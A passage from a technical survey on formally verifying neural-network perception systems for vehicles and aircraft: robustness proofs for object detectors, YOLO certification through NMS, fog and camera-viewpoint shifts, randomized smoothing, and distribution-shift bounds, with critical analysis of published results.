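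The same study shows that a guarantee can shrink quickly along a chain of modules. In landing systems of this kind, a second network finds the corners of the detected runway, and Cohen and colleagues compared their detector results with published ones for such a network. The detector passed all the test cases with noise up to 0.0002, but the second network did so only up to 0.00000001, so the two together tolerate no more than 0.00000001. Over a single approach to the runway, the guarantee was weakest when the aircraft was far away. For one distant image, a brightness change of 0.002 lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34. The actual IoU may have been higher, because relaxation can underestimate it.

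Elboher and colleagues ran a larger experiment on three datasets: handwritten digits on a black background (MNIST-OD), runways (LARD) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). Their networks have five or six layers. They tested the first 100 images of each dataset at 17 perturbation sizes, for 1,700 queries per dataset, with τ = 0.5. They also compared their method with Cohen and colleagues' method on part of this data, with a limit of five minutes per query. The best competing configuration combined the exact IoU calculation with a less computationally demanding form of bound propagation.

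| Method | Digits: safe | Digits: unsafe | Digits: unknown | Runways: safe | Runways: unsafe | Runways: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best configuration of Cohen and colleagues | 240 | 0 | 440 | 263 | 0 | 457 |
| Elboher and colleagues | 183 | 240 | 257 | 135 | 259 | 286 |

On the digits, Elboher and colleagues settled 423 of 680 queries, while the competing method settled 240. The entire gain came from counterexamples. They proved fewer cases safe than the competing method, which took about a hundredth of a second per query, compared with 2.7 seconds for theirs. If both methods are sound and ran on the same queries, at least 57 of the 257 queries their method left unsettled are safe, and running both would settle at least 480. The comparison omits the strongest configuration from the earlier study, which Elboher and colleagues could not run at their perturbation sizes. That configuration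 had certified 97.2% of the runway boxes at ε = 0.0004, while the faster one certified 8.3%.

The runway figures are inconsistent. The table lists 135 safe and 259 unsafe cases, 394 in total, but the text gives 434 solved. The row contains 680 queries, while every competing row contains 720. With 434 solved cases, the row would also total 720, so either the safe or the unsafe count is probably 40 too low. The paper reports about 70% more solved queries than the runner-up. For the runways, the advantage is 65% if the text is right and 50% if the table is.

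The 680 cases mix tiny perturbations with larger ones, and a different choice of sizes would have given a different share of safe verdicts for the same network. The figure of 183 out of 680 is therefore not the detector's chance of being safe. The count also depends on the quality of the networks. The runway network's average IoU is only 0.52, barely above the threshold, so some of the unsafe verdicts may concern images that it already got wrong without any perturbation.

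The choice of τ strongly affects how robust a detector looks, because a higher τ makes the requirement stricter. For the traffic signs at ε = 0.01, the number of counterexamples per 100 images rose from 4 at τ = 0.5 to 28 at 0.6 and 58 at 0.7. At ε = 0.0001, the number of proved images fell from 100 to 84 and then 55. A change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one 8-bit intensity level, and the network's average IoU on the signs is 0.732, so much of the drop from 84 to 55 probably comes from boxes that missed the 0.7 threshold before any pixels changed. For a car, the right τ depends on how far off a pedestrian's box can be before the planner leaves the pedestrian too little room.

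The counterexamples are arguably more useful than the proofs. A person would hardly notice a change of 0.01, which is less than three shades, and an engineer can add the altered image to the training data. The proofs are less informative about a real detector because the networks are so simple. Brückner and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind as verifying toy models that output four coordinates for a single object.

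### An earlier attempt at Boeing

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021), Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues applied a verifier called Venus to a network that Boeing had built. The network labels a whole image as "vehicle" or "person", or as a novel object if neither score is high enough. The paper calls it an object detection system, although it draws no boxes. Size was already the main obstacle, as the network has roughly 100,000 neurons and takes colour images of 255 × 255 pixels, far larger than those in the usual verification benchmarks of the time.

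Venus translates the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes it to a commercial solver. The first attempts ran out of memory or time. Kouvaros and colleagues then exploited the fact that a neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few neurons in the previous layer. With the improved version, they tested 20 correctly classified images and allowed two hours for each query.

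| ε | Proved robust | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Proving robustness took about 42 minutes on average at the smallest ε. At the largest ε, Venus found a pixel change that made the detector classify a vehicle as a novel object.

The "novel" label makes this study relevant to rare inputs. Boeing trained the network only on vehicles and people, then used aeroplanes to test whether it would detect unfamiliar objects. If Venus proves the network robust on one image of an aeroplane, small changes to that image cannot make the network call the aeroplane a person. The proof doesn't cover a different aeroplane, another unfamiliar object such as a sofa on the runway, or the many images that the network already gets wrong. Boeing had tuned the thresholds to balance a false alarm rate of 20% against an overall error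 rate of 30%.

### The same street in fog

Suppose that a verifier has proved a detector robust around a clear daylight photograph of a street with a pedestrian 50 metres away. How much fog does the proof allow? The standard optical model gives the brightness I of a pixel in fog as

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

where J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. The fraction t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) used this model to add fog to clear street photographs. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) adds that visibility is about 3/β, and that the official definition of fog is visibility below one kilometre, which corresponds to a β of at least 0.003 per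 metre.

Let the pedestrian wear a dark coat with J = 0.2, and let the fog have a brightness of A = 0.9. In the thinnest air that qualifies as fog, t is e^(−0.15), or 0.861, and the coat brightens from 0.2 to just under 0.3. In general, the pixel changes by (A − J)(1 − t):

| Visibility | β (per metre) | Change in the coat's pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 130 km | 0.000023 | 0.0008 |
| 10 km | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
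| 1 km | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 0.54 |

Cohen and colleagues certified 27.8% of their runway boxes at ε = 0.0008. For this pedestrian, that ε would permit a haze with a visibility of 130 kilometres, which is exceptionally clear air. The thinnest fog changes the coat by about 120 times that ε, and by about 1,000 times the ε at which Venus proved all 20 of Boeing's images robust. The brightness values here are only plausible guesses, but no reasonable choice would close the gap. Fog also changes everything beyond 50 metres more than it would change a coat of the same brightness, and a single pixel that changes by more than ε puts the image outside the set the proof covers.

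The proof also doesn't cover more ordinary changes. If the pedestrian takes one step, pixels at the edge of her coat go from the colour of the coat to that of the wall behind her. Even in clear weather, this can easily change a pixel's value by 0.3 or more.

Enlarging ε to 0.10 would not help because the neighbourhood would also contain images that no camera can form, as Ghalan and colleagues argue for night-time images. Elboher and colleagues already found counterexamples at 0.01, and Venus found them on half of the images for Boeing's network. Such a counterexample would not show that fog is dangerous. Fog moves all the pixels at a given distance towards the same brightness, so it cannot form an arbitrary pattern.

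Cohen and colleagues also tested brightness changes, which add the same amount to every pixel. On the runways they certified 66.7% of the boxes against a brightness change of 0.008, compared with 27.8% against independent noise a tenth as large. Robustness is much easier to prove when the change has one adjustable number than when it has one for every pixel. Fog of uniform density over a known scene also has only one, β, so a verifier could let β vary instead of the individual pixels.

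## Certifying YOLO detectors

Cohen, Elboher and their colleagues verified networks that have only a few layers and predict a single box. Commonly used YOLO detectors take a 640 × 640-pixel colour image and return thousands of candidate boxes, which NMS then filters. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic proofs infeasible for networks of this size. They prove a deterministic statement about NMS alone and give a probabilistic guarantee for the rest of the pipeline.

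### What grows with the network

Memory is the first obstacle to certifying a YOLO detector with linear relaxation, which bounds each neuron by linear functions of the network's inputs. A 640 × 640 color image has 1,228,800 input values, so the lower bounds alone for a layer with a million neurons can take 1.2 trillion coefficients, or about 4,900 gigabytes at four bytes each. Convolutional layers need fewer coefficients because each neuron depends on only a patch of the image, but the patches widen from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues, whose server had 503 gigabytes of memory, estimate that even basic bound propagation on a YOLO network may need more than 5,000.

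Running time grows with the number of unstable neurons, since each one can double the number of cases the verifier must check. Ladner and colleagues describe two image classifiers of the same design, one wider than the other. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 658 of 10,000 test images for the narrower network and 1,433 for the wider one. A second pair, trained to withstand perturbations four times as large, had 134 and 132 timeouts, so extra width does not always make verification harder.

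The number of inputs that can vary may matter more than the number of weights. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition of the annual competition, VNN-COMP, with results that included these:

| Benchmark | Varying inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generators | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
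| Classifiers trained to be provably robust | 3,072 or more | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 weights and the image generators up to 68 million, yet α,β-CROWN resolved nearly every query for both. The classifiers take whole images as input. Their designers also chose the test images partly for difficulty, so the last two rows overstate how often the verifier fails on typical images.

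### What worst-case hardness implies

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A VNN-COMP benchmark that turns logical formulas into networks shows why it is hard. For the clause "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network can have one such neuron per clause, and further neurons that rule out inputs between 0 and 1. An input for which every clause neuron outputs 0 is then an assignment that makes the whole formula true. Finding such an assignment is the classic NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every case of it quickly.

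This result does not imply that any particular detector is hard to verify. The ACAS Xu benchmark also consists of ReLU networks, and α,β-CROWN settled all 186 of its queries with a limit of about two minutes each. The result also does not rule out fast verifiers that are sound but incomplete, since these may return "unknown". Difficulty depends on more than the function a network computes. Another benchmark uses ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its neurons are unstable, which makes the same property harder to prove.

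Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once, but nobody knows an equally short check that works for every proof, so users mostly have to trust the verifier's code. In 2026 the organisers counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. These counts include cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but did not supply it. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

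### The competition's YOLO benchmark

VNN-COMP includes a reduced version of YOLOv2, an early member of the YOLO series. Its designers replaced most of the network with a much smaller one. The reduced version takes a colour image of 52 × 52 pixels and outputs a grid of 13 × 13 cells, with 125 numbers per cell. These numbers describe five boxes per cell, or 845 in total, while Liu and colleagues count 25,200 boxes for a full-size YOLO network.

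The benchmark has 72 queries and allows about five minutes for each. A tool must either prove that, for every permitted change to the image, at least one box still predicts the object with confidence above a threshold, or find a counterexample. This condition applies to the network's raw output, before NMS.

A traffic-sign benchmark in the same competition tests three classifiers, which label a sign but don't have to find it. It has 45 queries, with perturbations from 1 to 15, presumably in 8-bit shades. Its designers' most accurate network labels 96.5% of German test signs correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese ones. The Belgian and Chinese tests include only the kinds of sign that also occur in the German set, so this is close to pure covariate shift. A smaller benchmark of 39 queries, cctsdb_yolo, combines YOLO with traffic signs, but only two of its inputs vary.

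Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, with α,β-CROWN again in first place. The 2026 edition ranked 13 tools. The runner-up was Vibecheck, a verifier its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 queries in the main track with no incorrect results, while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164.

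The organisers also tightened the rule for counterexamples in 2026. In earlier years a counterexample could lie slightly outside the permitted inputs, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both would count as correct. The input must now meet the specification exactly. If the resulting output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

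### How one score can delete the right box

A proof about the raw output can hold even when the car fails to detect the pedestrian. Suppose again that a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. The detector returns two boxes of that size, box A, 8 pixels too far to the left, and box B, 20 pixels too far to the left. In the settings that Liu and colleagues use, NMS discards boxes with a confidence below 0.25 and treats two boxes of the same class as duplicates if their IoU is at least 0.45. A and B are 12 pixels apart, so their IoU is 28/52, or 0.54, and NMS keeps at most one of them.

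| | IoU with the true box | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Box B | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Initially, NMS keeps A and discards B, so the detection is correct. Then a little noise in the image raises B's confidence by 0.03 and changes nothing else. NMS now keeps B and discards A. B's IoU is below 0.5, so the pedestrian counts as missed. The competition's YOLO property still holds, because the raw output still contains A, unchanged.

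### Sampling the network and proving the NMS step

Liu and colleagues certify one object at a time. They first estimate how far noise can move each number in the network's output by running the detector on 30,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image and recording the largest change in each number. This gives a range for each number. They then run the detector on another 5,000 copies and stretch all the ranges by a single factor, so that they contain these new outputs too.

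Because the second batch fixes only that one factor, the number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the output. For at most a share α of noisy images to fall outside the ranges, with confidence 1 − β, the theorem behind the method requires

$$N \;\geq\; \frac{2}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 2 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}$$

samples in the second batch. With α and β both at 0.0099 this is about 2,000, so 5,000 is ample. Using the same theorem to bound all 25,200 boxes separately would take more than 11 million samples.

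The next step, which is deterministic, looks for a box that is safe for every combination of outputs within the ranges. A safe box always has the right class, enough confidence and enough overlap with the true box, and no inaccurate box of the same class can overlap it enough to delete it while having at least the same confidence. If the ranges let A's confidence fall to 0.60 and B's rise to 0.62, A is not safe because B could delete it, but if B's confidence can't exceed 0.59, A is safe. An optimisation solver checks all the combinations, including those that no sample produced.

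This check is sound, but it can fail even when the detector never loses the pedestrian. For example, A may survive for some outputs and a third accurate box for all the others, so that no single box survives for every output. The check can also fail because the ranges contain combinations that the network never produces. When the solver finds a combination that loses the object, the method draws more samples to estimate that combination's distance from the nearest real output. It then removes a ball of that radius from the ranges and repeats the NMS check.

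Liu and colleagues run this refinement only once, because each round lowers both percentages in the guarantee by about one point. That round raised the certified IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average. If the check still fails, the method returns "unsafe", which may only mean that it found no proof.

Liu and colleagues tested medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 on 100 everyday photographs with 527 labelled objects. They let each input value change independently by up to 1/255 or 2/255, which is one or two 8-bit shades. For the largest YOLO11 network, the method certified about 374 objects at one shade and 325 at two, calculated from the reported percentages. They then drew a million further noisy images for each object, and about four of the 374 certified objects and two of the 325 failed at least once. Across all the networks, 98.6% to 100% of the certified objects survived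 the million images, but the method had not certified 3% to 15% of all the objects that survived.

Run times ranged from 43 to 147 seconds on a server with eight graphics processors, so the method is practical in a laboratory but too slow for a moving car. Liu and colleagues also tried 40 images from their own autonomous vehicles. The detector still detected every certified object in these images, but the noise was at most two-thirds of a shade.

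### What the 98% covers

With 37,000 samples per object, the method guarantees with 98% confidence that at most 2% of noisy images lose the object. The 2% refers to the noise encountered in use, and the 98% refers to the random samples drawn during certification. The NMS proof adds no error because it holds for every output in the refined ranges, so the only risk is that the network produces an output outside them.

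Running the complete detector, including NMS, on 194 randomly perturbed images without a failure would give the same guarantee and is far simpler. If the detector's failure rate were above 2%, the chance of 194 successes in a row would be below 0.98¹⁹⁴, which is just under 2%. Liu and colleagues don't compare their method with this test. Their longer procedure does add a safety margin, because the solver looks for the worst combination in the ranges and not just the worst sample. Nearly all the certified objects survived a million noisy images, so by the rule of three, detection of each of those objects probably fails in fewer than three images per million. The formal guarantee is much weaker, since it would allow the detector to miss a pedestrian in one frame in 50.

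A deliberate perturbation can do far more damage than noise within the same limits. Liu and colleagues ran an attack that uses the network's gradients to search for the most harmful perturbation. The resulting IoU differed from the certified bound by about 0.5 on average, mostly because the attack pushed the IoU far below the bound, which would be impossible if the bound were deterministic and valid.

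The change could also arise without an attacker, for example as a uniform brightening. The pedestrian's box contains 12,000 input values, so brightening the whole box by the permitted maximum ε raises their sum by 12,000ε. Independent noise, uniform between −ε and ε, typically shifts the sum by only about 63ε (one standard deviation), because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. A uniform brightening by one shade is about 190 standard deviations from what the sampling produces, so a certificate could be valid even if that brightening always hid the pedestrian.

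Liu and colleagues defend the narrower aim by arguing that robustness to likely noise is enough for practical deployment, and that demanding robustness to every change in a neighbourhood often makes a network perform much worse. Their argument is reasonable for electronic noise in a camera sensor, which is roughly independent from pixel to pixel. They also concede that the guarantee depends on an assumed distribution of perturbations. The method accepts any distribution that one can sample independently, so an engineer could use simulated fog.

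### Retraining the detector

A certificate applies to one set of weights, but companies keep retraining and updating their perception software. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) study how much a new version's certified robustness can differ. They trained ten copies of a small classifier on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They used α,β-CROWN to verify each copy on the same 100 images.

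At ε = 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the copies. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was only 0.057 points. A second set of ten networks classified photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost, and the standard deviation of the certified share across these networks reached 11.8 points.

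The contrast with accuracy is smaller than it looks, because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a fixed accuracy, which keeps the accuracies close together. The digit networks' average certified share also falls steeply in this range, from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to seeds that differ by only about 0.001 in the perturbation they tolerate. Some of the spread may also come from the verifier, since an image counts as uncertified if the verifier times out after five minutes. But a manufacturer that has promised a certified share at a fixed ε would still see that share vary widely between versions.

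These were small classifiers, and nobody has shown that YOLO detectors vary as much. If they do, a detector's certified share before retraining is a poor estimate of its certified share afterwards, even when both versions are equally accurate on the test images. The certification would then have to be repeated after each retraining. For the 527 objects in the study by Liu and colleagues, at 37,000 samples each, this would take up to 19.5 million runs of the network each time.

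A company could train several copies with different random seeds and keep the one with the highest certified share. To test whether the best copy would stay ahead on new images, Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves and compared each network's results on them. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.966 for the digits but as low as 0.311 for the Mars images. Part of that weakness may be chance, since there were only ten networks and 50 images in each half. Still, a company that selects a detector this way should measure its certified share again on images not used in the selection.

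## Proofs against modelled shifts

An engineer can add the fog formula to the network as an extra first layer, so that a verifier can vary the fog's density. Suppose the pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 0.2, the wall close to her has a brightness of 0.5, and a simple detector finds her whenever the wall is at least 0.2 brighter than the coat. Fog multiplies the difference of 0.3 by t, the fraction of light that reaches the camera. At 50 metres, t is at least 0.861 if visibility is a kilometre or more, so the difference stays at or above 0.258 and the proof succeeds. A pixel neighbourhood large enough to contain the same foggy images also allows the coat to brighten by 0.10 while the wall darkens by 0.10, which reduces the difference to 0.1. The proof then fails because the neighbourhood includes images that fog cannot produce.

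The specification for a modelled shift has the form

$$\forall \kappa \in B:\ Q(f(T(x,\kappa)))$$

where x is a recorded image, T is the model that turns it into a shifted one, and κ is the setting of the shift, such as the density of the fog, which may take any value in the range B. A proof of this kind is only as relevant to the road as T is accurate.

### Learning the shift from examples

No short formula is known for how snow changes an image of a road sign. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) therefore train a second network, a generator, to produce the shift. The generator takes an image and a list of numbers called a latent code, and outputs a shifted version of the image. Different codes give different shifts, such as more or less fog. Wu and colleagues connect the generator's output to the classifier's input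 and treat the two as one network. For a fixed original image, the verifier checks that the label is correct for every code within a distance δ of a central one. The guarantee is deterministic and covers every image the generator can make from those codes.

The generator's last layer was the hard part to verify because it uses sigmoids, while most verifiers are designed for ReLU neurons. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a brightness between 0 and 1, and the layer needs one for every value in the image. Wu and colleagues first enclose each curve between two straight lines. The verifier may then find a false counterexample, which uses points between the lines but off the curve. If it does, they add a bound made of two line segments that meet on the curve, placed to exclude the false counterexample, and rerun the verifier. On images with fog, this refinement increased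 the largest δ they could prove by 5% to 12% on average.

They tested the method on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and for small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). For each type of shift they took 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly, and allowed 20 minutes per proof. The table gives the number of images certified for some of the shifts.

| Shift | Images | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
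|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | digits | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Scale | digits | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Shear (slanting the image) | digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation | digits | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Brightness | photographs | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Fog | photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |

δ is a distance between latent codes, and its effect on the picture depends on the generator and even on the individual image. The results therefore don't show that these classifiers tolerate five times as much brightness change as shear. The density in the fog formula can be converted into metres of visibility, but nobody can say what visibility corresponds to a δ of 0.2. A manufacturer would have to work that out before using the 64% in a safety case.

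The proofs revealed a difference in robustness between classifiers with nearly the same test accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained digit classifiers in four ways and compared them on sheared images. Two of the classifiers had accuracies of 78.7% and 79.5% on images from the generator, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier certified 37.0% of the test images for the first and 73.8% for the second. The best classifier, which had trained on examples of the shift, reached 96.5% accuracy, and the verifier certified 86.6% of its test images. Knowing the shift in advance helped a great deal, so classifiers may do worse on shifts that nobody expects.

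All of these networks label whole images and do not draw bounding boxes around objects. Wu and colleagues note that the networks are also smaller than commonly used image classifiers.

### Moving the camera

Geometry can replace the learned generator when the shift is a change of viewpoint. If a camera turns or moves, its picture of a flat surface such as a road sign changes by a homography, which sends each point (u, v) to a new point (u′, v′). The horizontal coordinate, for example, becomes

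$$u' = \frac{h_{11}u + h_{12}v + h_{13}}{h_{31}u + h_{32}v + h_{33}}$$

and the vertical one has the same denominator. The division produces perspective, which simple rotation, stretching and slanting of the picture cannot. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, calculate the coefficients from the camera's position and angles, and then try to prove that the label stays correct over a whole range of positions or angles.

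For each pixel in the new view, their algorithm finds the corresponding place in the original image and blends the four nearest pixels there. This gives the pixel's brightness as a function of a variable such as the camera's angle. The function is an irregular curve, and the verifier needs straight lines that stay above and below it. The algorithm samples the curve at several angles and fits lines to the samples, but these lines may cross the curve between samples. To correct them, the algorithm uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a quantity can change.

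Suppose that a line meant to lie below the curve is too high by 0.01 at 0° and by 0.03 at 1°, and that this error changes by at most 0.1 per degree. Between the two samples the error can then be at most

$$\frac{0.01 + 0.03}{2} + \frac{0.1 \times 1}{2} = 0.07$$

If the error at a further sample, taken at 0.5°, is 0.02, the same calculation bounds the error at 0.04 in the first half of the range and 0.05 in the second. Lowering the line by 0.05 therefore makes it a valid lower bound at every angle, sampled or not. Durand and colleagues repeat this for all pixels and pass the lines to Venus, the verifier that Kouvaros and colleagues used on Boeing's network.

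The table shows the percentage of images that the method certified when the camera turns by up to 5°. The networks come from the verification competition, and each dataset contributes 100 images.

| Rotation of the camera | Digits | Photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (up or down) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (left or right) | 25 | 7 | 0 |

The traffic-sign networks also had no certified images when the camera moved by up to a metre in any of three directions. Venus ran out of time on 178 of the traffic-sign queries, so the verifier's limits account for part of the result. The lines also leave a narrow band in which each pixel can vary independently, and a violation inside that band may not match any real viewpoint. Durand and colleagues nevertheless attribute the result to the networks, which earlier work had found fragile under ordinary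 pixel noise. Using a more realistic border in place of the black one that appears when an image rotates made no difference.

They also tested a network that reports whether a runway is visible. They certified 16% of its test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°. In a car, rotating the camera by 1° shifts an object 50 metres ahead as far across the image as moving the object 87 centimetres sideways, so a useful proof would have to cover a shift at least that large.

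Signs and road markings suit this method because they are flat. If a camera moves sideways past a pedestrian, however, the new image shows part of the wall behind her that was hidden in the original, and no rearrangement of the original pixels can supply it. Pure rotation about the camera's centre avoids this problem for scenes of any shape. In the competition tests, Durand and colleagues varied only one angle or direction at a time, while a car on an uneven road changes several at once.

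### When the car ahead turns or brakes

Deterministic methods have not been extended to the large detectors that combine camera images with lidar. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives such detectors a probabilistic guarantee against two changes: the car ahead turns by up to 30° in either direction, or its distance varies between 10 and 15 metres. It uses the CARLA driving simulator to produce the camera image and lidar points for each angle or distance.

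Their method, randomized smoothing, alters the detector. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the detector on each noisy copy, and uses the median of the results. A small change to the input can move this median only so far, because the noisy copies of the old and the new input overlap heavily. For a confidence score, the median after the change is at least as high as a lower percentile q of the scores before it, where

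$$q = \Phi\left(-\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}\right)$$

Here a is the size of the change to the image divided by the strength of the noise added to it, b is the same ratio for the lidar points, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, the square root is 0.5 and q is 0.31. Huang and colleagues count the car as detected if the confidence is at least 0.8. If 69% of the noisy copies score at least 0.8 before the change, their median confidence after it is also at least 0.8.

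To cover the full 60° of rotation, Huang and colleagues divide it into 600 steps of 0.1° and draw 1,000 noisy inputs for each. The certificate covers every angle, including those between the steps, but there is at most a 5% chance that it is wrong because of unlucky samples. They also assume that the sensor data change most at the ends of each step, which they tested by experiment but did not prove.

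The next table gives the share of 62 simulated scenes certified for each change, first for detecting the car and then for placing a box whose IoU with the true box is above 0.5.

| Detector | Sensors | Turning: detected | Turning: box | Distance: detected | Distance: box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
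| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues report 100% certified detection and 53.23% certified IoU under rotation, but the two figures come from different detectors. FocalsConv is certified to detect the turning car in every scene, but has no certified box in any. For CLOCs, at most half the scenes can have both certificates. A planner needs both the car's presence and its location.

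Smoothing can also worsen a detector's performance. For rotations within 20°, the ordinary CLOCs detector stayed above the confidence threshold at all tested angles in every scene, while the smoothed version did so in only half of the scenes. For rotations within 30°, the proportion fell to 3% for the ordinary version but remained at half for the smoothed one. Whether smoothing helps therefore depends on how far the car ahead is likely to turn.

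All the test scenes came from the simulated town that supplied the training data, and the images measured 64 × 87 pixels. These certificates do not cover any other town, simulated or real.

### Defining a bend by the network's own neurons

A specification such as "if the road bends right, don't steer left" refers to the content of the image, so a single shifted photograph doesn't help to formalize it. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried to prove such specifications for a network developed by Audi. The network outputs the car's next waypoint and its orientation there, without intermediate bounding boxes.

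A small extra network, called a characterizer, learns to recognise images in which the road bends right. It takes as input the values of neurons close to the output of Audi's network, rather than pixels, so the condition "the road bends right" and the forbidden output "steer far left" depend on the same few neurons. The verifier can ignore the earlier layers and search for neuron values that meet the condition and produce the forbidden output.

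If the neurons may take any value, the verifier finds combinations that no road image produces. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the range of each neuron's values on the training images and allowed only values within it. These separate ranges were often still too loose. For example, if two neighbouring neurons both vary between 0 and 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, separate ranges would allow one to be 0 while the other is 1. In such cases, they also recorded the range of the difference between the two neurons.

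The proof assumes that neuron values stay within the recorded ranges on the road, which a monitor in the car can check for every frame. The check is easy because these values, unlike fog density, are known exactly. Under this assumption, Cheng and colleagues proved for some cases that Audi's network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, and they suspect a flaw in the network itself.

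An unfamiliar image can defeat this arrangement without triggering the monitor. Suppose the road bends right, but snow hides the lane markings and the neurons take values typical of a straight road. All the values are in range, so the monitor raises no alarm. The characterizer detects no bend, so the theorem places no restriction on the steering. The theorem is still true of the neurons, but the characterizer's output no longer matches whether the road bends right.

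Cheng and colleagues allow for an imperfect characterizer by weakening the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the characterizer misses it. This probability can be high even when the characterizer misses many bends. If 5% of images show right bends and the characterizer misses one bend in five, γ is 1%. The guarantee is then 99%, although the proof leaves out 20% of the bends, the only images it was meant to cover. The value of γ also depends on the mix of images, and all the recorded data came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany.

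For some conditions, the method gave no usable characterizer. When Cheng and colleagues tried to recognise vehicles in adjacent lanes, the characterizer did hardly better than chance. Their explanation is that the network's last layers keep only the information needed to choose a waypoint. Those layers are therefore a poor basis for defining an object that the network has learned to ignore.

### Bounding the average loss after a shift

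One can also try to bound a network's average loss for every shift up to a certain size, without modelling any particular shift. Let P be the distribution of images during training and Q the distribution on the road. Let g(x) be the expected loss on image x, for example the probability that the detector misses the pedestrian in it, and let R_P and R_Q be the averages of g over P and Q. The transport distance W₁(P, Q), also called the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance one must move the images of P to turn P into Q.

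Under covariate shift the labelling rule stays fixed, so g does not change. Suppose also that g is L-Lipschitz, meaning that two images at a distance r from each other differ in loss by at most Lr. If each image X from P is paired with the image X′ it becomes under the cheapest way of moving them, then

$$R_Q - R_P = \mathbb{E}[g(X') - g(X)] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}[L\,\|X'-X\|] = L\,W_1(P,Q)$$

and therefore

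$$R_Q \leq R_P + L\,W_1(P,Q)$$

With L = 10 and W₁ = 0.5, the bound allows the average loss to rise by up to 5. If the loss cannot exceed 1, the bound is vacuous. To keep the possible rise below 0.05 with the same L, W₁ must be below 0.005.

For camera images, even 0.5 is a tiny distance. Adding the same amount c to all 1,228,800 values of a 640 × 640 colour image moves it by a Euclidean distance of about 1,109c. A W₁ of 0.5 therefore corresponds to brightening every image by 0.00045, roughly a ninth of one 8-bit shade. Brightening every image by 0.10 gives a W₁ of about 111, so a useful bound would need an L below 0.0005. Other distance measures change these numbers, but they also change L.

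Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, warn that a small W₁ does not imply a small change in loss unless something limits L. In their counterexample, a predictor always answers 0, and the correct answer is always 0 before the shift and always 1 after it. The inputs hardly move, but the loss jumps from 0 to 1. As they acknowledge, the example breaks the rule that labels stay fixed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of L.

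For example, suppose that every image contains a pedestrian, so the label is fixed, and that a detector finds her only if her contrast with the background is at least 0.25. The contrast is always 0.26 in the training images and always 0.24 in a light haze. This change of only 0.02 raises the miss rate from 0 to 100%. The loss has a step at 0.25, so no finite L applies.

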